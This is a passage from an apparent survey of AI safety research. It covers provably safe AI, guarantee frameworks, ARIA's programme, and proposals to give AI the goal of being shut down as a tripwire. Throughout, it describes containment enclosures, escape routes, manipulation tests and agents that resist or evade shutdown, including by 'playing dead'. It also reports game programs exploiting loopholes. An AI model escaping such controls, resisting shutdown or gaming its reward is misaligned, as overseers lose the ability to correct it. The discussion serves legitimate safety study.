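The proofs would protect people only if machines required them. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, check each program's proof and run nothing without one. They considered an attack in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. Under their scheme, the design software, the data centre, the DNA machine and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the attack could fail at any stage. Further rules, also built into secure hardware, would control how people could change the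 safety rules, for instance by specifying a voting procedure.

They expected the deployed programs to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, whose inner workings looked too messy to verify. A network would learn a task, and another AI would then turn what the network had learned into code. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a toy case in which an automated tool analyzed a trained network and wrote Python code for the algorithm it found. Tegmark's team then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training set, though addition is much simpler than what a language model does.

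The paper's subtitle calls this the only path to controllable general AI. The argument relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, not his incompleteness theorem. Under the completeness theorem, a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in every situation that fits them. Since a computer has only finitely many states, Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find.

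In principle, one could prove limits on what a finite machine can do by checking every state, given a complete description of the machine. But the proof might be too long to find or store, and a description of the chip doesn't include its surroundings. Computability theory also limits what can be proved about arbitrary programs, although designers can choose to write programs that are easy to verify.

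### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, turned several such proposals into a common framework. Tegmark and Omohundro were among the 17 authors, as were the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A "guaranteed safe" AI is one with a quantitative safety guarantee, which comes from three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world.
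- The specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier checks that the AI, or each of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model.

The verifier's guarantee might be a proof that a harmful outcome is impossible, or only that its probability is below one in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues ranked many ways to build each component, including some described below.

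| Component | Weak version | Intermediate version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Assumptions hidden in the training data | Cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited | Models proved to agree with the laws of physics |
| Specification | Human judges' intuitions | Handwritten rules for a few limited properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | Automated search for inputs that cause failures | A proof short enough for a person to read |

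They held that only the top three of their eleven levels of verification give strong guarantees. Testing falls short because testers may miss something. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

In the simplest version of the DNA task, a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would make only those. Omohundro described this version in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), a defence of the framework by Nora Ammann, who, like him, helped write it.

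The specification is then that the machine makes only sequences on the list. The world model describes the machine's hardware and what an attacker can do to it. For example, it might include the assumption that an attacker can send the machine any message but cannot open its case. The verifier checks a proof that the control program starts the chemistry only after finding the requested sequence on the list. This is the same kind of proof as the one for the crossroads. Testing could not replace the proof, because there are about 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of 200 letters.

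A machine that never makes anything also meets this specification. Dalrymple and colleagues avoided that in a more ambitious version, which requires the machine to accept sequences that are good for human health and reject dangerous ones. For each order, an AI would have to show that the risk of harmful use is below a cautious limit. This version requires much more knowledge of biology than the simple one, which only compares strings of letters, because its world model has to relate the structure of molecules to disease.

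Shutting down an AI is not always safe. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested monitoring a working AI for signs that its world model is wrong and disabling the AI if any appear. But switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so they also required a backup that can bring the system to a safe state.

Errors in the world model limit how long a guarantee lasts. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, then a plan proved safe for n steps is safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Small risks add up over these steps, as they would over an AI's many unproved rewrites. Proving the plan safe does not remove these risks, as proving the rewrites safe would, because the model could be wrong at each new step.

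A less specific model can sometimes avoid this. Nobody can predict exactly what a person will do, but a model can include a set of possible behaviours, all of which the verifier must check. The guarantee then holds as long as the person's real behaviour is in the set. A larger set is more likely to include it but makes the proof harder, and may rule out every useful action.

Dalrymple and colleagues also hoped to reduce the safety tax, the usefulness or money that developers give up for safety. Developers must repeat tests for every new AI, but they could reuse a good world model and specification.

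### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this framework through a programme first led by David Dalrymple. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the programme's budget at £59 million. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis, the original aim in early 2024 was to show that the most advanced AI could have real economic impact in safety-critical fields.

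One part of the programme would develop a language and a platform for writing world models and specifications, and for checking proofs. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists mathematical work for this part at universities including Tallinn, Manchester and Kent. ARIA also funded six teams from fields such as law, economics and philosophy to study how specifications could reflect society's values.

Another part would train AI systems to use these tools. DevelopmentAid's grants listing, *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025), describes a call for a single organisation to lead the second phase of this work, with a budget of £18 million. ARIA stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. ARIA (2025) explained that it would probably have chosen nobody, because it now expected many of the necessary AI abilities to arrive soon "by default".

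In 2026 Ammann took over from Dalrymple. ARIA expanded the work on languages and tools and moved towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. It has since backed eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware already in use. ARIA says the projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Under a further call, ARIA accepts proposals at any time and reviews them every quarter.

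So far, ARIA has described mathematical theory, a set of tools it plans to make openly available, and projects still under way. None of these is a general AI with a guarantee about its effects on the world. The new targets are easier to handle than a power grid or a living cell, because people wrote the rules that determine what a program does.

### How a proof can be correct and the system still fail

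MIRI used cryptographers' failures to show what security proofs leave out. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could break his encryption system could also find the prime factors of a large public number. Factoring such a number seems to be very hard, but nobody has proved that it is, so the system's security depends on an unproved assumption.

Ron Rivest soon found another problem with Rabin's system, in which the sender squares the message, divides by n and transmits the remainder. An attacker might trick the user into decrypting a number of the attacker's choice. Suppose n is 77 and the attacker squares 10, which leaves a remainder of 23. The numbers below 77 whose squares leave 23 are 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the user's machine decrypts 23 as 32, the attacker subtracts 10 to get 22. The largest number that divides both 22 and 77 is 11, one of the secret factors.

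Rabin's proof was correct, and it also explains why the trick works. It shows that anyone who can decrypt can factor n, and the attacker exploits the user's ability to decrypt. Rabin's security requirement did not cover this kind of attack. Other attackers have used error messages, as Daniel Bleichenbacher did against a version of RSA in 1998, or measured a computer's power consumption and radio emissions.

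The specification for the DNA machine could have a similar gap. Even if the machine followed its list exactly, a customer might order two permitted sequences and join them in a laboratory to make a forbidden one. Ammann's proposal for screening DNA tries to cover everything someone could assemble in a laboratory, which is much harder to specify than a list of single orders.

Sometimes the proof is wrong. In 2007 a team published a new type of digital signature with a four-page security proof. Two years later, other researchers showed that the signature was easy to break and that the proof contained an error. Having a computer check every step would prevent most mistakes of this kind, but it would not have prevented the attack on Rabin's system.

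The physical machine may also differ from its mathematical description. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Rowhammer, an attack on computer memory. Someone might prove from a circuit diagram that a program cannot change memory cell 2. But if the program changes cells 1 and 3 on either side very quickly, the electromagnetic disturbance may alter cell 2 anyway. If the DNA machine stored its list in such memory, an attacker might add a sequence without breaking any rule in the proof.

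A better model could include this disturbance, but its designers would have to know about it first. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted proofs for hardware to cover every physically possible attack. They suggested sensors for heat, radiation, pressure and movement, and a mechanism that erases the machine's secret keys when the sensors detect tampering. As they acknowledged, an attacker could then disable the machine by setting off the mechanism.

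### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argued that problems like these rule out strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats, at least in the near term. Dickson directed this five-part argument at both Tegmark and Omohundro's paper and the later framework.

**Proofs apply to symbols, not to the world.** Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They proved that certain bugs could not make the software fail, but their proofs did not cover the landing itself or a short circuit in the computer. Dickson cited estimates that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%. Dickson expected proofs about AI to cover only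 rough approximations of the world for short periods.

Ammann replied that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model can predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Ammann also argued that short guarantees can be enough when there is a reliable backup. Suppose an AI drives a car at a steady 20 metres per second, and the backup can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared. The backup needs 40 metres to stop the car, plus another 4 metres if handing over control takes 0.2 seconds. A monitor that lets the AI drive only while the next 44 metres are clear can keep renewing its guarantee for the whole journey, provided that the brakes work and nothing enters the gap.

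Omohundro replied that engineers already build bridges that last for centuries, using rules that computers could check. A critic objected that these rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and exploit what the rules leave out. This is a serious objection to using such rules to check designs produced by an untrusted AI, the case in which Omohundro considers proof essential.

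Dickson also complained that supporters promise a failure rate of zero. This is fair to say of Tegmark and Omohundro, who wrote about making harmful acts provably impossible, but Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly allow for a limit on the probability of failure. Such a limit is more than an estimate only if the world model is sound.

**The worst threats are too complicated to model.** Dickson argued that the only precise way to predict whether a new virus is harmful is to simulate it in a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated a very simple cell of two billion atoms for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

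Omohundro answered that the machine needs only the board's list and does not have to work out which DNA is safe. This avoids the simulation, but the board then has to make the biological judgement, and the machine can't make anything new until the board approves it. Ammann suggested checking whether any protein from a virus could help it enter a human cell, by modelling each viral protein with each protein on the cell's surface in a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If none allowed entry, the virus could not infect people.

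Ammann admitted that this is beyond current abilities and would also block some helpful gene therapies. It covers only one route to harm. Dickson had already mentioned another, inserting a dangerous sequence directly into human cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Ammann's reply shows that useful limits don't require a simulated body, but it is far from a general test for dangerous DNA.

They came closer to agreeing about chatbots. Dickson pointed out that nobody can predict where a chatbot's answer will end up or whom it will mislead, and that even a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context. Ammann agreed that the framework is not a promising way to build safe chatbots, and recommended it instead for tasks such as managing electrical grids and supply chains.

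**Nobody can measure the starting conditions.** A simulation needs this data as well as equations. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, mapping a whole brain would produce about a million petabytes.

Ammann and Omohundro both replied that proving a limit takes much less information than making a prediction. Omohundro's example was a weight on a spring. If no energy enters the system, the energy stored in the spring, ½kx², cannot exceed the total energy E, so the weight cannot move further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. With 2 joules of energy and a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, that is 20 centimetres, wherever the weight started and however long it swings. A critic doubted that anyone would find a similarly convenient law for a large neural network. Nobody has found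 one for human behaviour either, so their argument is strongest for machinery.

Dickson accepted that AI would get better at finding proofs but saw little sign that it would soon build the necessary models of physics and biology. Experts had spent millions of hours on those models, so even many AIs with expert human ability might not be enough. If the method has to wait for superhuman AI, it will arrive after the danger it was supposed to prevent. Ammann expected AI assistants to help people write models much sooner, as they already helped programmers.

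A buyer who receives a valid proof about a DNA machine still has to know that the machine in the room matches the proof, with no hidden changes or faulty parts. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine at all. Dickson concluded that such proofs would require continuous physical inspections. Ammann proposed using cryptography to tie each proof to a particular device, but granted that people would also have to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware. The cryptography narrows what inspectors have to look for, but they would still be needed.

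Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where researchers drafted the 2024 framework, but he is not one of its authors. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he supported formal verification in general but thought many papers claimed too much for it. In a comment on Ammann's post, he complained that supporters argue the method is feasible by discussing narrow, well-understood tasks, but argue the method is important by discussing the dangers of general AI. He called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. A defender answered that the framework was less than a year old.

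The complaint about scope is well founded. Ammann wants to contain a powerful AI and get useful work out of it without making its goals good. The AI could hide a message or a harmful side effect in an otherwise correct answer, so Ammann would require a second proof, showing that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit. Arbital's superhuman theorem-prover had the same limit and was safe but nearly useless. Ammann's AI could do more because the answer itself might be a valuable design. But few practical problems have only one correct answer, so Ammann would sometimes settle for limiting how much information the AI's choice of answer can carry.

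### What cheap proofs change

Machines have become much better at writing proofs. In 2020 an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of the theorems in Metamath, a large library of formal mathematics, and in 2022 a Meta system proved 82.6%. Developers have since trained language models on feedback from programs that check their proofs. Ammann reported in 2025 that success rates on miniF2F, a benchmark for automated theorem-proving, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year.

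This supports Tegmark and Omohundro's prediction that AI would take over the laborious parts of verification. It also makes sense of ARIA's decision to stop paying for AI development and put the money into applications. Proofs that are easy to produce could be especially valuable in cybersecurity. Ammann points out that an AI that finds bugs is as useful to attackers as to defenders. A proof, however, can show that a whole class of bugs is absent.

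A proof-checker only confirms that a conclusion follows from the definitions. Suppose a DNA machine is meant to reject every sequence on a list of pathogens, but somebody loads an empty list by mistake. An AI could quickly prove that the machine never makes anything on the list. The proof would be valid, but the machine would still make smallpox if given the sequence. A mathematician can often tell from the statement of a theorem whether it is the intended one. To judge the statement about the DNA machine, somebody also has to know what is on the list, which sequences are dangerous and what the hardware does.

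AI can help with some of this, and Ammann suggests having it search for surprising consequences of a specification, such as an order for smallpox that the machine would accept. But the people responsible still have to recognise that a consequence is bad. Ammann also wants them to be able to audit the finished model, because an AI with its own aims might introduce errors that suit it. As proofs become easier to produce, this human work will make up more of the total effort.

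### Why friendliness is harder to specify

The DNA machine has one kind of output, and a board can decide in advance which outputs to allow, whereas a friendly AI would have to deal with situations nobody had listed. Dalrymple and colleagues considered the apparently modest rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on who follows it and on many facts about the world, so the rule needs a very detailed world model. One could instead forbid advice the AI believes is harmful, but nobody can reliably read an AI's beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

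Designers often replace such a concept with something measurable. A hospital might measure poor care by the number of complaints. This may work until someone tries hard to reduce the number, because making it difficult to complain is easier than improving care. A more capable AI would be better at finding such shortcuts, so its specification would have to be more accurate. Learning the specification from human behaviour doesn't solve the problem, since different sets of preferences can explain the same behaviour, even with unlimited data.

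MIRI considered friendliness much harder to specify than either security or the safety of a device, because specifying it involves a lot of philosophy, which people are notoriously bad at. Biologists broadly agree on what a list of permitted DNA is for, even if the list might be incomplete, but there is no such agreement about what a good future for humanity would be.

Yudkowsky's 2004 essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* proposes the best-known indirect specification of an AI's goal, which describes how to find the goal without stating what it is. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had grown up closer together. It would then act on the wishes these improved versions of people shared.

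People's wishes might conflict even then. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act only where there is strong agreement, rather than pick a winner, and to require less agreement to prevent an action than to start one. If wishes conflicted on one question, the AI would hold back on that question. If people's improved selves did not want their wishes carried out in this way at all, the AI should replace itself with something they did want, or shut itself down in an orderly way.

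One might prove that a program follows a particular procedure for working out what people would want if they knew more. It is much less clear how anyone could prove that the procedure gives the right result, because "if they knew more" has no agreed mathematical definition and nobody can interview the better-informed people to check. An error could make the AI carry out a wish that nobody would have had, or shut down when people would have wanted it to continue.

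## Giving an AI the goal of being switched off

One reason to give an AI the goal of being switched off is that this goal is much easier to define than what people would want if they knew more. A 2016 result gives the idea a mathematical basis by showing that a small change to an ideal agent's rewards determines whether it avoids or seeks its own termination.

### An ideal agent that prefers to stop

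*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of a general intelligence. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It doesn't know what kind of world it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives the simpler ones more weight. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, and one that needs 20 bits starts with about one in a million. As observations come in, AIXI shifts weight to the environments that predicted them best. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward across all of them. No computer could carry out this calculation in full, so AIXI can't be built, but it is useful for proving theorems.

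Some programs stop producing output, and no general method can identify all of them in advance, so AIXI's probabilities for its next observation can add up to less than one. It might give a 60% chance to a red light, a 30% chance to a green one, and no chance to anything else. Martin and colleagues interpreted the missing 10% as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die, meaning that it will receive no further observation and so cannot choose another action. They proved that a reward-maximising agent treats death exactly like entering a state it can never leave, where every reward is zero, even if nobody programs that zero into the agent.

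The zero makes the sign of the other rewards important. Suppose an agent receives a reward of −0.1 at every step, and each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9. Staying on for ever is then worth

−0.1 − 0.09 − 0.081 − … = −0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = −1.

An agent that receives −0.1 at each step shuts down, because shutdown is worth 0 and staying on is worth less. Adding 0.2 to every reward makes each step worth +0.1 and staying on worth +1, so the agent avoids shutdown.

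This is surprising because adding the same amount to every reward usually doesn't change what an agent does, just as giving every student ten extra marks doesn't change the class ranking. Here it changes the agent's choice because an agent that has shut down doesn't get the extra 0.2. If it did, shutdown would be worth 2 and staying on 1, so the agent would shut down as before.

Martin and colleagues proved both halves of the result for an agent that already knows its environment. If all its rewards are negative, the agent takes an action that is certain to kill it immediately whenever one is available. If none are negative, it avoids such actions as long as some other action offers more than zero.

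AIXI has to learn how dangerous its world is, but its evidence is biased because it never observes its own death. Suppose it starts with even odds between a safe world and one with a 10% risk of death at every step. After surviving ten steps, it gives the dangerous world a probability of 26%, and after 50 steps only 0.5%, even if the danger is real. By the same reasoning, an agent that wanted to die and kept pressing an unreliable switch would become increasingly convinced that the switch didn't work.

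The paper ends by tentatively proposing an agent with negative rewards as a kind of tripwire. Designers of an ordinary tripwire must state the condition that sets it off, and a sufficiently intelligent AI may find a way round any condition they can state. The proposed agent needs no such condition, because it would destroy itself as soon as it was competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself further. Martin and colleagues added that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to end itself would be a significant design problem.

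### The same effect in trained systems

Programmers have run into this effect by accident. In one kind of imitation learning, a second program compares the learner's behaviour with recordings of an expert and rewards the learner for being hard to tell apart from the expert. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that these methods implicitly give a reward of zero once an attempt is over. One common reward formula is always positive, so the learner gains by dragging out the task, while another is always negative, so it gains by ending the attempt early.

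They illustrated the positive case with a task that an expert finishes in two moves, earning rewards of 0.3 and 0.477. A learner can instead make the first move, go back for a reward of about zero, and then make both moves. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the expert's route is worth about 0.77 and the detour about 1.06, so the learner earns more by taking the detour. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed this by having the system learn a reward for the finished state instead of leaving it at zero. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two tendencies "survival bias" and "termination bias".

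A more recent experiment comes closer to an off switch. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes a program that trains while an expert stands by with an emergency stop. In one test, being stopped carried a reward of zero, not a penalty. The program still learned to avoid it, because a stop ended the attempt and with it all later rewards. It avoided stops so strongly that its success rate at the task collapsed. Calculating rewards as though the attempt had continued after the stop fixed the problem.

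These programs learned over many attempts, and a new attempt began whenever one ended. They show that a designer can accidentally give a system a strong preference for or against stopping, but they don't show how a system would respond to a shutdown unlike anything in its training.

The effect doesn't depend on rewards. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can influence whether somebody presses its shutdown button. Given six assumptions about the agent's preferences, it will try to prevent the press if it prefers what would happen without one, and try to cause the press if it prefers what would happen after one. An agent that does neither must be exactly indifferent between the two outcomes, and the proposals below don't aim for that indifference.

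### Mr. Meeseeks

In May 2023, Eric Zhang's post *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* suggested deliberately giving an AI the goal of being switched off. The title refers to a character in the cartoon *Rick and Morty* who is summoned to do one task. A Meeseeks finds existence painful and vanishes when the task is done, so it works hard to finish.

Zhang's AI would have the goal of carrying out its operators' task and a stronger goal of being shut down. Normally only the operators could shut it down, but the AI could shut itself down if it solved a "tripwire problem". The problem would have to be hard enough that the AI could still do its ordinary work, yet easy enough that it could solve the problem long before it could do anything dangerous. Zhang advised making the problem too easy rather than too hard, since people can switch an AI back on if it stops too soon, though they should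 think hard before doing so.

Different tripwire problems could detect different abilities:

- A generally difficult problem puts a ceiling on how capable the AI can become before it stops.
- An easy problem just outside the AI's permitted subject catches an AI that has begun to think about other things. An AI built for chemistry might get a simple puzzle about computer networks.
- A problem that is visible only to an AI that understands its own situation detects that understanding.

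In the comments, Zhang described using a narrow AI to design nanotechnology, much as the program AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. He did not expect the AI to solve the alignment problem. If it stayed narrow, it would do its job and the tripwire would be unnecessary. If it unexpectedly began to reason about strategy and the wider world, it would shut itself down. People would not get the nanotechnology, but they would survive and could try something else.

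He guessed that "shut yourself down" is a much simpler idea to build into a machine than either obedience to correction or the improved wishes of humanity. One commenter thought the plan needed so much control over the AI's goals that developers who had it could simply give the AI good goals. The commenter saw more promise in using the shutdown goal only as a warning. Developers would train a series of increasingly capable AIs that wanted nothing except to shut down. The first to manage it would show roughly where the danger began, and the developers would build nothing stronger until they knew how to make it safe. Zhang agreed that this version was better because it needed fewer assumptions. However, it gets no useful work out of the AIs.

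Slime Mold Time Mold's *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment* (2026), a half-joking blog post, proposes much the same plan, drawing on a list of programs that exploited loopholes in their instructions. One program playing the video game *Road Runner* killed itself at the end of the first level to avoid losing in the second. Another paused *Tetris* forever when it was about to lose. Both programs had the goal of protecting a score, not of dying, but stopping was an easy way to protect it and harmed nobody.

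The post is useful mainly for stating the arrangement's requirements. The task has to be easier for the AI than killing itself, and killing itself has to be easier than killing its operator. Then, if the AI expects people to switch it off once it finishes, doing the task is its easiest way to die, and if it escapes, it kills itself. Slime Mold Time Mold adds that people could test for the goal by offering the AI a way to die and seeing whether the AI uses it. The post also considers a milder design, in which the AI loses points for every second it is active and can put itself to sleep. That seems less safe, because an AI that wanted to sleep undisturbed would have a reason to act against anyone who might wake it.

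### Goldstein and Robinson's barriers

The philosophers Goldstein and Robinson developed the idea in the most detail, first in a 2023 draft and then in the journal *Philosophical Studies*. Their approach, which they call "beneficial goal misalignment", gives an AI the goal of being shut down. This goal is of no use to anybody, but it is easy to define and achieve, unlike the human goals that most work on AI goals tries to match.

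The barriers that make the AI useful can be in its surroundings or in how it is built, and should ideally hold until it develops a dangerous ability. Goldstein and Robinson call this an "unfriendly environment" and give several examples. If the worry is hacking, people put the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic lock. If the worry is internet access, they put the shutdown instructions on a website. If a robot should stay in one room, they put its button in the next room. To detect disobedience, they order the AI not to shut down, so that it can reach its goal only by learning to disobey.

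An AI that can't hack into the safe holding its off button has to bargain for access. People offer it access in return for finished work, and the AI does the work because that is its best route to the button. If it gains the dangerous ability to hack, it opens the safe and shuts itself down.

**An easier goal to specify.** A designer has to describe a safe goal and then find a reward that teaches it. Human flourishing and friendliness fail at the first step, but shutdown could be defined as the AI's use of computing power falling below a set level, which a computer can measure. To teach this goal, Goldstein and Robinson suggest putting a shutdown button in the training environment and giving the AI a large reward for pressing it. The same goal would suit an AI that runs a business or one that writes software, whereas a safe goal for making paperclips would have to be replaced for each new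 job.

They acknowledge that an AI might come to care about the button instead of the shutdown, which would give it a reason to disconnect the button and keep pressing it. To prevent this, they suggest building the goal into the rewards themselves, as in the example with −0.1 per step. Training might still produce some other goal by mistake, as it might with any design.

Some agents built on language models keep their goals as written text, so a developer can type in "your goal is to be shut down". In the comments on the draft, Goldstein also proposed counting such an agent as shut down once it stops adding to its stored memory, but a critic pointed out that it could still act without storing anything new. Shutdown is easy to define for a program on one computer but harder to define for one that runs as many copies.

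**Less reason to seek power.** Even a modest goal can lead to extreme behaviour, which Goldstein and Robinson call "entrenchment". Suppose an AI's utility is 1 if there are at least a thousand paperclips and 0 otherwise. It makes a million and is 99.999% sure it has succeeded, so its expected utility is 0.99999. Any action that raises this to 0.999999 is an improvement, however much it harms everybody else. If the AI never becomes completely certain, it always has a reason to recount the paperclips, make spares and gather resources, until it is competing with people for them.

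An AI that has shut down cannot check or guard the result. It would have to take any precautions before its first successful attempt, and Goldstein and Robinson argue that it would usually do better to skip them, because trying to overpower people first would give those people a chance to intervene.

The strength of this argument depends on how reliable the button is. Suppose a button works 99% of the time and the AI gets only one try. If the AI presses it at once, it has a 99% chance of reaching its goal. If it took control of the building first, it could raise the button's reliability to 99.99%, but if people caught it, they would keep it running for ever. Taking control would be worthwhile only if the AI's chance of doing so without being caught were above 0.99/0.9999, or about 99%. With a button that worked half the time, a chance of just over 50% would be enough. A shutdown-seeking AI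 therefore needs a highly reliable off switch, and it must be able to tell that the switch is reliable. Goldstein and Robinson add that people who noticed an attempt to take control could let the AI shut down, although an AI that expected this would have a reason to make the attempt.

Goldstein and Robinson also borrow an argument from René Descartes, who held that a thinker can be certain of its own existence. Although an AI may wrongly believe that it has made a thousand paperclips, it can't wrongly believe that it has ceased to exist, because it must exist to believe anything. If shutdown means ceasing to exist, the AI never has to worry that it failed without noticing. It may still wonder whether somebody will switch it back on. They therefore prefer a goal of permanent shutdown to a temporary one, which might lead the AI to set up defences for the time when it is off.

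A company that has released an AI would normally have to keep checking whether it has learned to hack or to get around its restrictions. A shutdown-seeking AI would act as an automatic tripwire, because it would use the new ability to switch itself off, which would alert the company. The AI would therefore work for the company only until the company lost control of it, and then it would switch itself off.

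One possible objection is that this goal gives the AI a special reason to acquire dangerous abilities, since they could help it reach the shutdown button. Goldstein and Robinson reply that such abilities help with most goals, so other AIs would want them too and would use them for worse things. A footnote in the draft proposes a different goal, "shut down if you can". An AI can satisfy this goal either by shutting down or by never developing the ability to do so, which leaves it no reason to develop that ability. But an AI without the ability would already have met its goal, so people could no longer offer it shutdown in exchange for work and would have to give it a second goal.

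If the AI found an unexpected way to shut itself down before doing any work, its makers would learn that the barriers were too weak and could improve them for the next version. Goldstein and Robinson consider this the main attraction of the goal, because it lets people make mistakes safely. They also describe a more limited use, in which a company develops its methods on shutdown-seeking AIs, which are unlikely to hurt anyone, and then uses those methods to build AIs with ordinary goals. This would reduce the safety tax on the finished product but remove the tripwire.

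### Conitzer's safety valve

A boiler's safety valve opens when the pressure gets too high. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) asks whether an AI could have a similar valve that responds to its intelligence. An AI intelligent enough to be dangerous may also be able to stop anyone from switching it off. But if it wants to be off, its growing ability makes shutdown more likely.

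Conitzer describes two ways to get useful work from such an AI. The first is to make shutdown its primary goal and the work a secondary goal, which it pursues if it can't shut itself down. The AI then has to balance the two goals correctly. Zhang's AI is of this kind. The second is to make shutdown its only goal and promise that people will shut it down once it has done a reasonable job. This approach, which Goldstein and Robinson use, requires the AI to believe that people will keep their word.

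For example, suppose an AI values shutdown at 100 and an hour of good work at 1. If an hour spent trying to escape has a one in 1,000 chance of success, the attempt is worth 0.1, so the AI does better to work. If the AI becomes more capable and the chance rises to one in ten, the attempt is worth 10, so it stops working and tries to escape. It makes this switch when the chance passes 1%. If shutdown had absolute priority, though, even a one in a billion chance would outweigh any amount of work, and the AI would never do any. Conitzer thinks it should be possible to get the AI to try briefly and then give up. He recommends exits that an AI either finds straight away or never finds.

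The AI would sit inside two nested enclosures and communicate with people through a restricted channel such as text messages. The outer enclosure would be as strong as possible. The inner one would be deliberately weak, so that an AI with any ability approaching a dangerous level could escape it. A simple, fast and reliable off button would sit between the two.

The inner enclosure needs a separate exit for each ability its designers are concerned about. To detect unrestricted access to the web, they could set up a public web page that opens the enclosure when anybody visits it, and tell the AI the address. To detect a talent for manipulation, they could include puzzles about what people are thinking, which should be easier than manipulating a real person. The web page might also detect this talent, since an AI that could manipulate people could presumably persuade one of them to visit it.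 If an AI could manipulate people but couldn't get out, the inner enclosure would be too strong.

Conitzer suggests giving the AI the goal of pressing the button and thereby shutting down, quickly and without otherwise affecting the world much. If its only goal were to press the button, it might find a way to do so without being shut down, and then press it repeatedly to make sure. If its only goal were to be shut down, it might choose a terrible method, such as blowing up the world.

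Most plans for an off switch rely on somebody recognising the danger and acting on it, but people may misjudge a very capable AI or keep it running because they benefit from it. A safety valve does not rely on good judgement or self-restraint at that moment, though it does require both from whoever sets up the enclosures and decides what to do after the AI has stopped. It also differs from monitoring an AI for dangerous plans, because a monitored AI may try to avoid detection, whereas this one has the goal of setting off the alarm.

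Conitzer proposes using the method alongside other safeguards. Developers could use every technique they have to make the secondary goal safe, then add the shutdown goal in case they had failed. Methods for limiting an AI's side effects would make the combination safer, because they would help ensure that an AI that got out did nothing except press the button. The enclosures might also help against dangers their designers had overlooked, because an AI developing an unforeseen ability might first acquire one they had foreseen, and stop.

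He could not show that adding the goal never does harm, because an unexpectedly powerful AI might be wonderful, and the goal would have caused it to be switched off. Adding the goal is harmless only from the viewpoint of people who would rather not take that chance.

### Proving that a machine will still stop

Conitzer sketches a proof that people who used the method would never create a dangerously capable AI, but the proof relies on strong assumptions about both the AI and the people. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) prove a narrower result, that under certain conditions an AI that reliably shuts down in one setting will also do so in a slightly different one. They mention the agent with negative rewards as a possible starting point, calling it "fairly safe" but not very useful.

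The theorem concerns agents that earn close to the highest possible reward. Suppose that in the original setting, every strategy within some margin of the best one shuts down in fewer than 20 steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar setting, every strategy within half that margin of the best shuts down in fewer than 21 steps on average. Two settings are similar if they have nearly the same rewards and respond to actions in nearly the same way. The designer chooses what counts as shutting down, and could require the agent to stop within five minutes, or to stop without having created any other agents, though it may be hard to measure whether the agent has created others.

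Such a proof covers a modest part of what MIRI wanted, since it shows that one kind of behaviour will survive a change in the agent's surroundings. It does not apply to an AI that rewrites its own goals, and the designer has to know what reward the agent is actually pursuing. For language models, which may not be pursuing any reward, Gunter and colleagues proved a separate limit on how quickly the chance of not shutting down can grow as the inputs change.

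The theorem about rewards also does not cover agents that "play dead". Gunter and colleagues showed that even an arbitrarily small change to the setting can create a state that is almost identical to being off, except that the agent can leave it, and can lead an agent that used to shut down to go there instead and later start up again. A designer who wants to rely on the theorem therefore has to rule out such states separately.

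## Designing an AI that neither seeks nor resists shutdown

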